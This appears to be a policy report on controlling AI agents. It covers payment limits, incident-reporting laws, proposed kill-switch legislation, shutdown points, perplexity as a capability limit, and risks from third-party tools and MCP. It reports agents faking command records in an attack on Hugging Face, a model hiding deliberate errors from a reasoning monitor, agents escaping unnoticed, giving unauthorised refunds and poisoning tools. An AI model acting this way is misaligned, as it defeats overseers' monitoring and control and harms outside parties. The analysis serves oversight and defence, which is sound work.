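| Log | Up to $2,000 per invoice, from an approved supplier with unchanged bank details | The agent pays, and the payment system records it | The accounts supervisor reviews the records every Friday |
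| Ask a person | More than $2,000, or any new supplier or change of bank details | The payment waits, and without an answer it doesn't go out | The accounts payable manager |
| Stop | Unapproved payments would exceed $50,000 in a day | The payment system refuses the payment and suspends the agent's access | The system stops the agent, and the financial controller decides when it may restart |

The company set the limit at $50,000 because it could lose that much in a day without serious trouble. Small invoices totalled $35,000 on its busiest day last year, so ordinary work should rarely reach the limit. The company records a named person and a deputy for each role. The on-call security engineer may also stop the agent at any time.

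The payment system has to add up the day's payments across every copy of the agent before it releases each payment. If a monitor checked the total only every half hour, an agent sending one $2,000 payment a second could send $3.6 million between checks.

The three levels depend on each other. If each approval takes five minutes, sixty a day take five hours, and the manager will soon want to raise the 2,000-dollar limit. Suppose the company raises it to 5,000 dollars, and 35 invoices a day, averaging 3,200 dollars, no longer need approval. Payments made without approval then rise from 20,000 to 132,000 dollars on a normal day. To avoid stopping the agent on normal days, the stop limit would have to be far above what the company can afford to lose, so the company would do better to keep the 2,000-dollar limit and pay for the five hours.

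Even with these rules, the agent could overpay by 30,000 dollars a day without reaching the limit if it failed to notice duplicate invoices. By Friday's review the company would have lost 150,000 dollars, three times the loss it meant to allow. A person or an ordinary program should check for duplicates daily. In joint guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks.

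Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent. As the Gulf News piece points out, the company has to find out which payments are pending, which are complete and which it can still stop. Its procedure might be:

1. Freeze the outgoing queue and cancel every payment the company still holds.
2. Get a list from the bank of all payments since the last one that a person verified.
3. Ask the bank to stop those it hasn't completed.
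4. For completed payments, ask the recipients to return the money, and report suspected fraud to the bank at once.
5. Correct the accounts and look for scheduled payments before the controller allows a restart.

The company can make this much easier by delaying the agent's payments for a few hours so that it can still cancel them. Nobody can reliably recall an instant transfer. If payments wait in a queue until five o'clock, the company loses no money when somebody finds a mistake at four. Most suppliers won't notice the delay.

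Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a stricter version of the stop limit for its payroll agent, according to its case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them. A cap this tight works for payroll because the company knows almost exactly what it will owe. Invoices vary more, so a limit on them has to be looser and catches less.

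### Harm to everyone else

All the numbers in the invoice example are there to protect the company's own money. If the agent could also send email, and it sent a malicious attachment to 5,000 suppliers, it would spend nothing and so wouldn't trigger any of the three levels. The company might lose some customers, but the worst harm would fall on the suppliers, who could go out of business.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so better management alone won't fix this. Suppose a company worth 10 million dollars runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing a billion dollars of damage to other people. The expected damage is a million dollars a year, but because the company can lose at most 10 million, its own expected loss is only 10,000 dollars a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for 50,000 dollars a year would cost the company five times what it could expect to save,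 even though the public would benefit far more than that. Guidance that ties controls to an organisation's own appetite for risk doesn't address this problem.

Losses that are tolerable for each company can also add up. If a shared flaw caused the same agent to overpay at 20,000 companies on the same day, and each company's stop rule worked as intended and halted the agent at a loss of $50,000, the total loss would be $1 billion. That is the threshold for catastrophic property damage under California's and New York's laws.

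The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that runs an AI assurance programme, has drafted an annex on catastrophic risk to help close this gap. It is still a draft, so deployers that ignore it are not violating a finished standard. Such an annex would make a real difference only if it added triggers that measure harm to outsiders, such as how many outside systems an agent has changed or how many people its actions could affect.

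Some of those triggers would be easy to set. An invoice agent never has a legitimate reason to enter another company's network without permission, so the limit can be zero, and a single confirmed case should stop every copy of the agent, however much money its owner has lost. Limits on harm that builds up through permitted actions, such as ordinary-looking emails or purchases, would be much harder to choose. An annex would also have to specify who decides. The financial controller is well placed to decide whether the company can afford to restart its payments, but someone who doesn't answer for the company's profits should decide whether the agent is safe for everyone else.

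## When must incidents be reported, and who can order a shutdown?

California and the European Union require developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Of the three, only the EU can make a developer withdraw a model. In the United States, a federal power to shut down a dangerous AI system was still only a proposal in early December 2026.

### Reporting deadlines

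| Rules and status | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53, in force | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed but not yet in effect | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
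| EU Code of Practice, in use | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, in use | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice, in use | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice, in use | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

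California and New York define a critical safety incident in largely the same way. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

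Only the part about deception can apply to a near miss, because the other parts require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophe to have happened. That part is narrow, and it is debatable whether it covers the faked command records from the July attack on Hugging Face, which were mostly aimed at an automatic scorer. The agents that entered an Australian Medicare portal in June apparently injured nobody, so without evidence of deception, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the incident under these rules.

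The state definitions don't require a model to be on sale, so an incident during internal deployment can count. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The European duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, so a research model that never leaves the laboratory may fall outside them.

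None of these deadlines is short enough to help officials stop a fast attack. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. If the incident qualified and the deadlines ran from that alert, a report would have been due on 22 July under New York's rule, 24 July under the European rule for cyber breaches and 3 August under California's. Deadlines also don't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

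California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations, but neither state's law lets officials withdraw a model. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It has had these powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

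The United States has no comparable federal duty. In June, Anthropic proposed one that would give developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company had previously backed state transparency bills, including SB 315 in Illinois.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a shutdown power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to do so. Companies would also have to report incidents and failures to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

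According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds depend only on the system's behaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal the developer never intended.

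The damage trigger is much lower than the catastrophe thresholds in the state laws, but it would usually be met too late, because officials rarely know within hours that a cyberattack has cost $100 million. The behavioural triggers can apply before anyone is hurt, but they are very broad. In OpenAI's replayed coding work, a monitor flagged Astra about once in 1,600 tasks. If a tenth of such cases counted as pursuing an unintended goal, an agent doing a million tasks a day would produce about 60 possible covered incidents daily.

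The main limit on this power would be that orders must be proportionate to the danger. Officials could tell the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability before resorting to a full shutdown. They would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm what it had done. The government could check compliance through audits and inspections.

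The bill might not have covered the July attack that prompted it. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. According to Anadolu Agency, the company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The model behind most of the attack was an unreleased research model with no customers or revenue, so the government might have had no power over it unless the law counted a company's models together.

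The fines might also be too small to deter the largest companies. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that a company could be fined up to $20 million for each day it violated an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and could hardly afford to disobey, but one with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine while it argued with the government.

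### Other shutdown proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate has not voted on the bill's merits. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

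*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET, lists several recent proposals, including Senate bill 5417 and an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September. It notes that some would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require that a shutdown be possible. California's order is meant to advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor can direct state agencies to work on one, but a new power to shut down private companies' systems would ordinarily need legislation.

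### What would show a "serious and immediate danger"?

A law could allow a shutdown order whenever an AI system posed a "serious and immediate danger", instead of listing many specific behaviours. Officials would then have to establish several facts quickly, using evidence held by different companies.

To show that the danger is serious, officials need to know what the agent can do and what it can access. An agent with a working password for a power company's control system is far more dangerous than the same agent on an isolated test server. To show that the danger is immediate, officials need to know that the agent is still running and roughly how close it is to doing harm.

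The developer usually has the model's reasoning and a record of its tool calls. The deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do and which accounts it was given, and the owner of the attacked system can see the damage. In July, an official would have needed both Hugging Face's evidence of the intrusion and OpenAI's records of its agents to know who should receive a shutdown order.

The developer also has a reason to interpret its own evidence favorably, since a shutdown would cost it money. If the law requires proof of danger before any shutdown order, the developer could delay the order by investigating slowly. A better rule would allow a brief shutdown on incomplete evidence and require much more evidence to extend it.

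The evidence officials need before ordering a shutdown depends heavily on what they propose to switch off and for how long. Suppose that suspending a popular model costs its developer and customers $200 million a day, and would prevent a $10 billion catastrophe if the danger is real. A one-day suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 2%. A seven-day suspension costs $1.4 billion, so the chance would have to be above 14%. Blocking a single suspicious account might cost only $10,000, which would be worthwhile if the chance were above one in a million.

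### Four places to switch off an agent

Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at levels ranging from the hardware that runs a model to the software through which it acts. A different party may control each level, and that party may not be the developer. The table lists who typically controls each one.

| Where the shutdown acts | Typical owner | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
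| Chips | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole data centre |
| Networks | Internet or network provider | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Model access | Developer | Suspend one account | Take the model away from everybody |
| Agent's software | Deployer or software supplier | Stop one agent | Disable the software for all its users |

If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can suspend that account without affecting other users. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing is harder to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that this may require several broader shutdowns at once, coordinated among the owners of the systems involved.

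Before issuing an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to check that it worked. Contacting whoever controls it could easily take hours if nobody has arranged this in advance. A government that wants the power to issue such orders should keep a list of people who can answer at any hour and rehearse with them.

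The CSET researchers compare kill switches to the automatic systems that stop refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. The comparison is useful partly because it shows two ways in which agents differ. A refinery's operator normally owns both the pressure gauge and the valve, and knows what pressure is dangerous. With an agent, one company may have the evidence of danger while another has the ability to shut the agent down, and there is no agreed threshold for danger.

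The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly apply to the developer, who can cut off access to the model. That is probably the best single place to start, because an agent usually has to call the model repeatedly. Cutting off access won't work for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

### The case for and against emergency powers

Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep a working way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to move money and operate infrastructure. A duty to build and test a shutdown mechanism would be valuable even if the government never used its power to order a shutdown. In July, OpenAI took ten days after its own alert to halt all use of the models involved, even though it wanted to stop them.

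A government power to order a shutdown is useful when a company refuses to shut down an agent or underestimates the harm to people who aren't its customers. An order could also protect a company that wants to stop but fears its competitors will carry on, provided the government can apply the same rule to all the companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against cyber intrusions. The July attack is evidence for his view, because it was over before either company knew the full story. But some incidents last longer. During OpenAI's ten-day shutdown, inspectors enforcing an order might have found the last running model sooner.

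Thierer also expects companies to aim for the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. This worry seems stronger for detailed safety rules than for a requirement to have a switch. A company that already has a good switch has little reason to replace it with a worse one just because the law would allow it.

His warning about misuse is harder to answer, because an administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked or to remove a model whose answers embarrassed it. Behavioural triggers as broad as those in the House bill would make it easy to find a pretext. A short time limit, published reasons and rapid court review would help, though reasons based on secret evidence about cyberattacks might be difficult to publish.

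Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach ordinary uses of AI, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds mean it wouldn't apply directly to most such software, but a hospital's prescription software might run on a model that the government shuts down. The bill addresses this by letting the government require a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, though an earlier version is a safe replacement only if it doesn't have the same fault.

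Some security specialists doubt that a general kill switch is possible. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared it to shutting down the whole internet, and advised companies to control their own agents and defend against everyone else's. This is good advice for a company, but it leaves victims dependent on their own defences even when the developer could stop the attack at its source.

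There is a strong case for requiring large developers to maintain and test a shutdown switch, and a reasonable one for letting the government order its use if the first order is short and as narrow as possible. If officials could shut down an entire model indefinitely on a finding that it pursued an unintended goal, they would have far too much discretion.

### The White House Accord

An emergency shutdown stops a model that already exists. Developers can also agree beforehand not to train more capable models until their safeguards improve.

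On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Sam Altman said the companies also agreed to set standards and best practices for safety.

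InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that the rules should be compulsory, because one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. OpenAI has focused instead on companies' lack of a common measure of when a model has become too capable.

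### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as that measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore roughly indicate general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

A model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

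log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and perfect prediction would score 0. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a score that developers promised not to go below.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relates OpenAI's scores to the abilities that appeared. The table's middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

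| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached, and new abilities expected |

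The differences look tiny, but part of Pachocki's point is that a small improvement in prediction can bring a large change in what a model can do. He says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could cause a rush of basic advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve their monitoring of the results.

This unpredictability supports having a general limit, because tests for known dangers can miss new ones. It also makes the limit hard to set, because nobody can show that 0.70 is the right place to stop without knowing what a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

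Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman want perplexity used "alongside other evaluations", and say the conditions for crossing the first limit should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still see what a model is doing.

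That condition suits agents better than the measure does, because an agent whose reasoning people can't monitor is dangerous to run with powerful tools, whatever its score. OpenAI already has some relevant evidence, since Astra could hide most of its deliberate errors from a monitor that read its reasoning.

### Objections to perplexity

Perplexity misses much of what makes an agent capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's score, although it greatly increases what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

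Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total of 200 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 220, their averages per token are 0.80 and 0.91. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the models with transformative abilities.

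A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could use longer tokens to make its model look less capable. Regulators could prevent this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would still need everyone to use the same test text, kept secret so that it didn't end up in training data.

Another difficulty is that text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the remaining avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports Pachocki's warning that smaller gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. An improvement of the same size would therefore increase danger much more near the floor than further from it.

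The most basic objection is that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can't show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", the credential that lets it use an outside service (O’Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). O’Shei would rather test in isolation whether agents complete tasks and respect limits on their permissions. Those tests measure dangerous behaviour more directly, but they stop being informative once most models score near the top, and models can sometimes recognise them. Perplexity may not share these weaknesses.

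Even some people with doubts about the measure welcomed its publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural thing to track and build limits around. Another METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, considered it much better than counting computing power, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing. That seems fair. A sudden fall in one company's score would be a good reason to look closely at its next model, but a score shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether an agent is safe to run.

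Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Outsiders can't verify even the published scores, which come from OpenAI's internal code.

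### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published his own proposal a few hours before Altman and Brockman's. He would have the law decide, where OpenAI relies on agreement between companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out five principles for the companies with the most advanced models:

1. They would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
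2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
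5. Regulators could block the training or use of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Letting regulators block internal use would fill a gap in most of the rules above. This power would have covered the research model in the July attack, and officials could have used it before anyone was harmed. But "unacceptable risk" is vague, like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", because Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values.

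The waiting period is the most concrete of the five. If a company needs 180 days to build its next model, a 90-day wait lets the newest model help for only half of that time. If AI assistance later cuts the work to 60 days, the model can't help with its immediate successor at all. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as development speeds up, which is when people most need the extra time. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which would leave the model available for 92% of a 180-day project.

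Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Diario TI reports that he presents these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them. His own argument about voluntary commitments also applies to these measures.

Some critics think even the compulsory version is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

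Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres, which would give American companies more time. That could be enough for a delay of weeks or months. If Lifland is right that the safety problem will take many years, export controls probably can't provide enough time, and a limit on American developers alone would eventually have to be lifted or extended to China by agreement.

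## Why are thresholds hard to set for agents that use third-party tools?

The laws and training limits proposed in 2026 apply mainly to the company that builds the model. But much of an agent's power to do harm comes from tools that other companies own. A deployer can add a tool, or a provider can change one, without the developer knowing.

### A test covers only the tools in the test

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes, as Jackson and colleagues did, that testers should often assess the whole deployed system. It counts the agent's memory and credentials as part of that system.

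No developer can test an agent with every combination of third-party tools. Twenty tools allow about a million combinations, and testing them one after another, at an hour each, would take 120 years. Testing each tool separately is quicker but misses dangers that arise only when an agent has two tools together. For example, an agent that can both read the customer database and send email can email the database to a stranger.

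Agents can also build up their own tools and habits. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this. In the memory test, the agent looked up past actions that had earned good feedback on similar requests. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and another AI model judged the answers.

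In customer service, adding the stored experience raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 100%. For example, agents offered unauthorised refunds because refunds had earned good feedback before. This kind of drift isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the stored experience.

In the tool test, the agent built and saved a tool, then faced a similar but more sensitive task. Depending on the model, it reused its own tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of 25 cases. The rate was zero before the agents had a tool library, partly because an agent with no saved tools can't reuse one. In a second test, agents looked for useful code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in repositories containing planted malicious code. They went ahead in 82% to 95% of 371 cases. A reminder to treat outside code as unsafe cut the rate from 95%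 to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but made almost no difference for Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS.

The memory and tool-reuse samples were small, and the tests measured unsafe behaviour rather than whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The results are still good evidence that testing an agent with no history can fail to show how it behaves once it has one.

One answer is to set thresholds on the model and its permissions together. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes restricting an agent's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. If the agent needs a risky affordance, the playbook proposes narrowing its permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the danger to agents having more authority than their task requires.

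*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) tries out a threshold that flags agents scoring highly on both autonomy and the risk of their most dangerous tool. It flagged seven of its 13 example agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) goes further and places a typical tool-using agent in its high-risk tier, largely because of how many outside systems the agent can reach. *AgentRiskBOM* uses its categories to decide which agents to review first. Categories this broad can help a company do that, but they would be useless as a reason to halt an agent.

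Retesting whenever the tools change would also require unnecessary tests, such as repeating a cyberattack test because a company gave its agent a calendar. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) argues for assessing what the tools let an agent do, such as running code or modifying documents, instead of listing the tools. A deployer could then retest when a tool adds a new kind of action or reaches a more sensitive system, but not when one calendar replaces another. Memory would need a separate rule, perhaps a monthly test, because it changes slightly with every task and no single change looks important.

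Few deployers could run a serious test of dangerous capabilities themselves. Developers could help by publishing the tools and permissions they tested with, so that deployers at least know when their own setup goes beyond what was tested. Testing with the most powerful tools available would cover more deployers, but it can't cover tools invented after the test.

### Nobody sees everything the agent does

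The standard way to connect agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Before MCP, connecting a model to a tool required vendor-specific code that programmers had to change whenever the model or tool changed (*Where Does MCP Security End?*, 2026). With MCP, any compatible application can use any compatible tool.

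The host is the application that runs the agent. It opens a separate connection to each server, and each server provides one or more tools. When the agent sends an email, the host passes the request to the email server, which sends the message and returns the result.

The host keeps the whole conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol's design principles, servers should receive only the information they need and shouldn't be able to see into one another. This protects privacy, since a calendar service doesn't need to read a patient's letters. But it also means that if a payroll server receives a request for bank details and an email server then receives a message to a stranger, neither has enough information to detect that one led to the other.

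| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its model and the model's replies | What happened inside a tool after a call | Access to the model on its own servers |
| Deployer | The task, the conversation and the tool calls made through its host | The model's internal activity, and work inside other companies' systems | The agent, its credentials and its connections |
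| Tool provider | Calls to its own service and their results | The reason for a call, and calls to other services | Actions on its own service, if it has built a way to cancel them |
| Affected party | Strange activity or damage on its own systems | Whose agent it is and what it will do next | Traffic to its own systems |

One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when a customer uses an agent in ChatGPT. When four separate companies fill them, it may be unclear who should act. IT Brew asks whether, when a company buys software with AI built in, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut off the AI.

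Usually only the deployer can apply a rule about a sequence of calls to different tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested such a rule on recorded agent runs. Once a session has read any data, their guard requires approval before any call that could send data to a destination the company hasn't approved. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether each call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

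The party affected by an agent's actions has the least information about the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which mark a request as coming from an agent and can show which one, along with live monitoring and activity logs at both deployers and tool providers. With an identifier, Hugging Face could have learned in July whose agents were attacking it. But an agent that fakes its command records, as some of those did, might also remove its identifier. The deployer's network should therefore attach the identifier, though an agent that finds an unguarded route out will still send requests without one.

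A gateway could record every call and check it against the deployer's rules. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this easier. According to the project's July announcement, each request now names the tool in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the header doesn't show details such as who will receive an email, so a gateway whose rules depend on them still has to read the message.

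Gateways are worse at judging whether a tool is safe to connect. A dishonest provider can hide instructions to the agent in a tool's description, an attack that researchers call tool poisoning. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to scan public servers for it. Of the 76 servers that answered, 63 required credentials to list their tools, which is sensible security but also keeps out anyone checking for poisoned tools. Seven were open to the scanner, and all were clean. That sample is too small to show much about how common poisoning is. Even if a third of all servers were poisoned, seven chosen at random would all be clean about 6% of the time. The data also date from June 2025, and most of the servers came from one commercial directory.

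Sohail proposes a public log of tool definitions that anyone could check without logging in. The log would show changes to a tool's description but not to its behaviour. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or the inputs it accepts.

### Small payments, large total

Suppose a company runs 500 agents and allows each to make payments of up to $1,000 without approval. If each agent makes one $1,000 payment, the company pays out $500,000 without triggering an alarm, because every payment is within the limit.

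A single payment system could add up all the agents' payments, as in the earlier invoice example. Agents that use third-party tools may not share a single system. If 200 of the agents pay through a bank, 200 through a card company and 100 through an online marketplace, the three services process 200,000, 200,000 and 100,000 dollars. An alarm set at 250,000 dollars on each service would never go off, even though the payments total 500,000 dollars.

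If the company wanted to cap the total at 100,000 dollars a day, it could allow each agent 200 dollars. But then an agent with a genuine 1,000-dollar bill couldn't pay it even if the other 499 had spent nothing. A shared limit would be more useful, and it would need:

1. **One running total across all three services.** Somebody has to keep it, and each payment has to carry the owner's identity so that it counts towards the right total.
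2. **A check and a reservation in a single step.** If 500 agents check the total at the same moment, each sees 100,000 dollars available, and all of them pay. Each agent must claim its 1,000 dollars as it checks, so that the 101st finds nothing left.
3. **A rule for payments with an unknown outcome.** When a request times out, the money may have gone anyway. The 1,000 dollars must stay reserved until the service confirms what happened.
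4. **Services that refuse any payment without a reservation.** Otherwise an agent with a card number could go around the limit.

Zhou and Zhang describe the same kind of reservation for purchases and point out a complication that ordinary software doesn't have. When a program gets no answer, it normally repeats the identical request, so the service can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead reword the order, split it in two or try a different shop, and duplicate checks won't catch these changed requests.

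In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each limited to $50,000 per purchase. The company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then prompted all of the agents to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, the company exceeded its total risk limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept every run within the total limit.

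Each purchase counts against the budget by the amount that would probably be lost after refunds and cancellations. For this workload, the cautious estimate was 52 cents per dollar, so a budget of 250,000 dollars allows about 480,000 dollars of purchases. Mohammadi also tried halting the fleet once losses reached the limit. When the delay in the loss figures was as long as the buying rush, the company lost 2.2 times its limit because the purchases had already gone through.

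The failure of individual limits in this simulation follows almost directly from arithmetic. The more useful finding is that the shared budget fails easily when its charges are wrong. With charges at half the right level, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the event that set off the buying also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, 59% of runs exceeded it, while the ledger showed nothing wrong. Recorded runs suggest that agents do act together. In one benchmark, a single planted instruction led on average to the same outside action in 84% of runs, although the agents were working on different tasks.

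The budget improves safety, but it also holds up ordinary orders, which had to wait until the next period once it ran out. During the rush, it let through only 14% of purchases. An attacker could exhaust it on purpose to stop a company from buying anything.

Many catastrophic harms have no obvious dollar value. For each type of harm, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares how much an agent could do with how much its controls could prevent or reverse, without adding different types together. It counts only controls that can act before the harm is done. A bank's ability to recall payments within a day provides no protection if thieves empty the receiving accounts within an hour.

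None of this helps much if the 500 agents belong to 500 companies. The developer may see that the agents all run on the same model, and the bank may see the payments, but neither has a reason to keep a common total. The companies also haven't agreed on a limit for that total.

### Work that continues after a halt

Suppose an agent asks a cloud company to copy a database to 40 new machines, and the deployer then halts the agent. The cloud company has already accepted the job, so it keeps copying.

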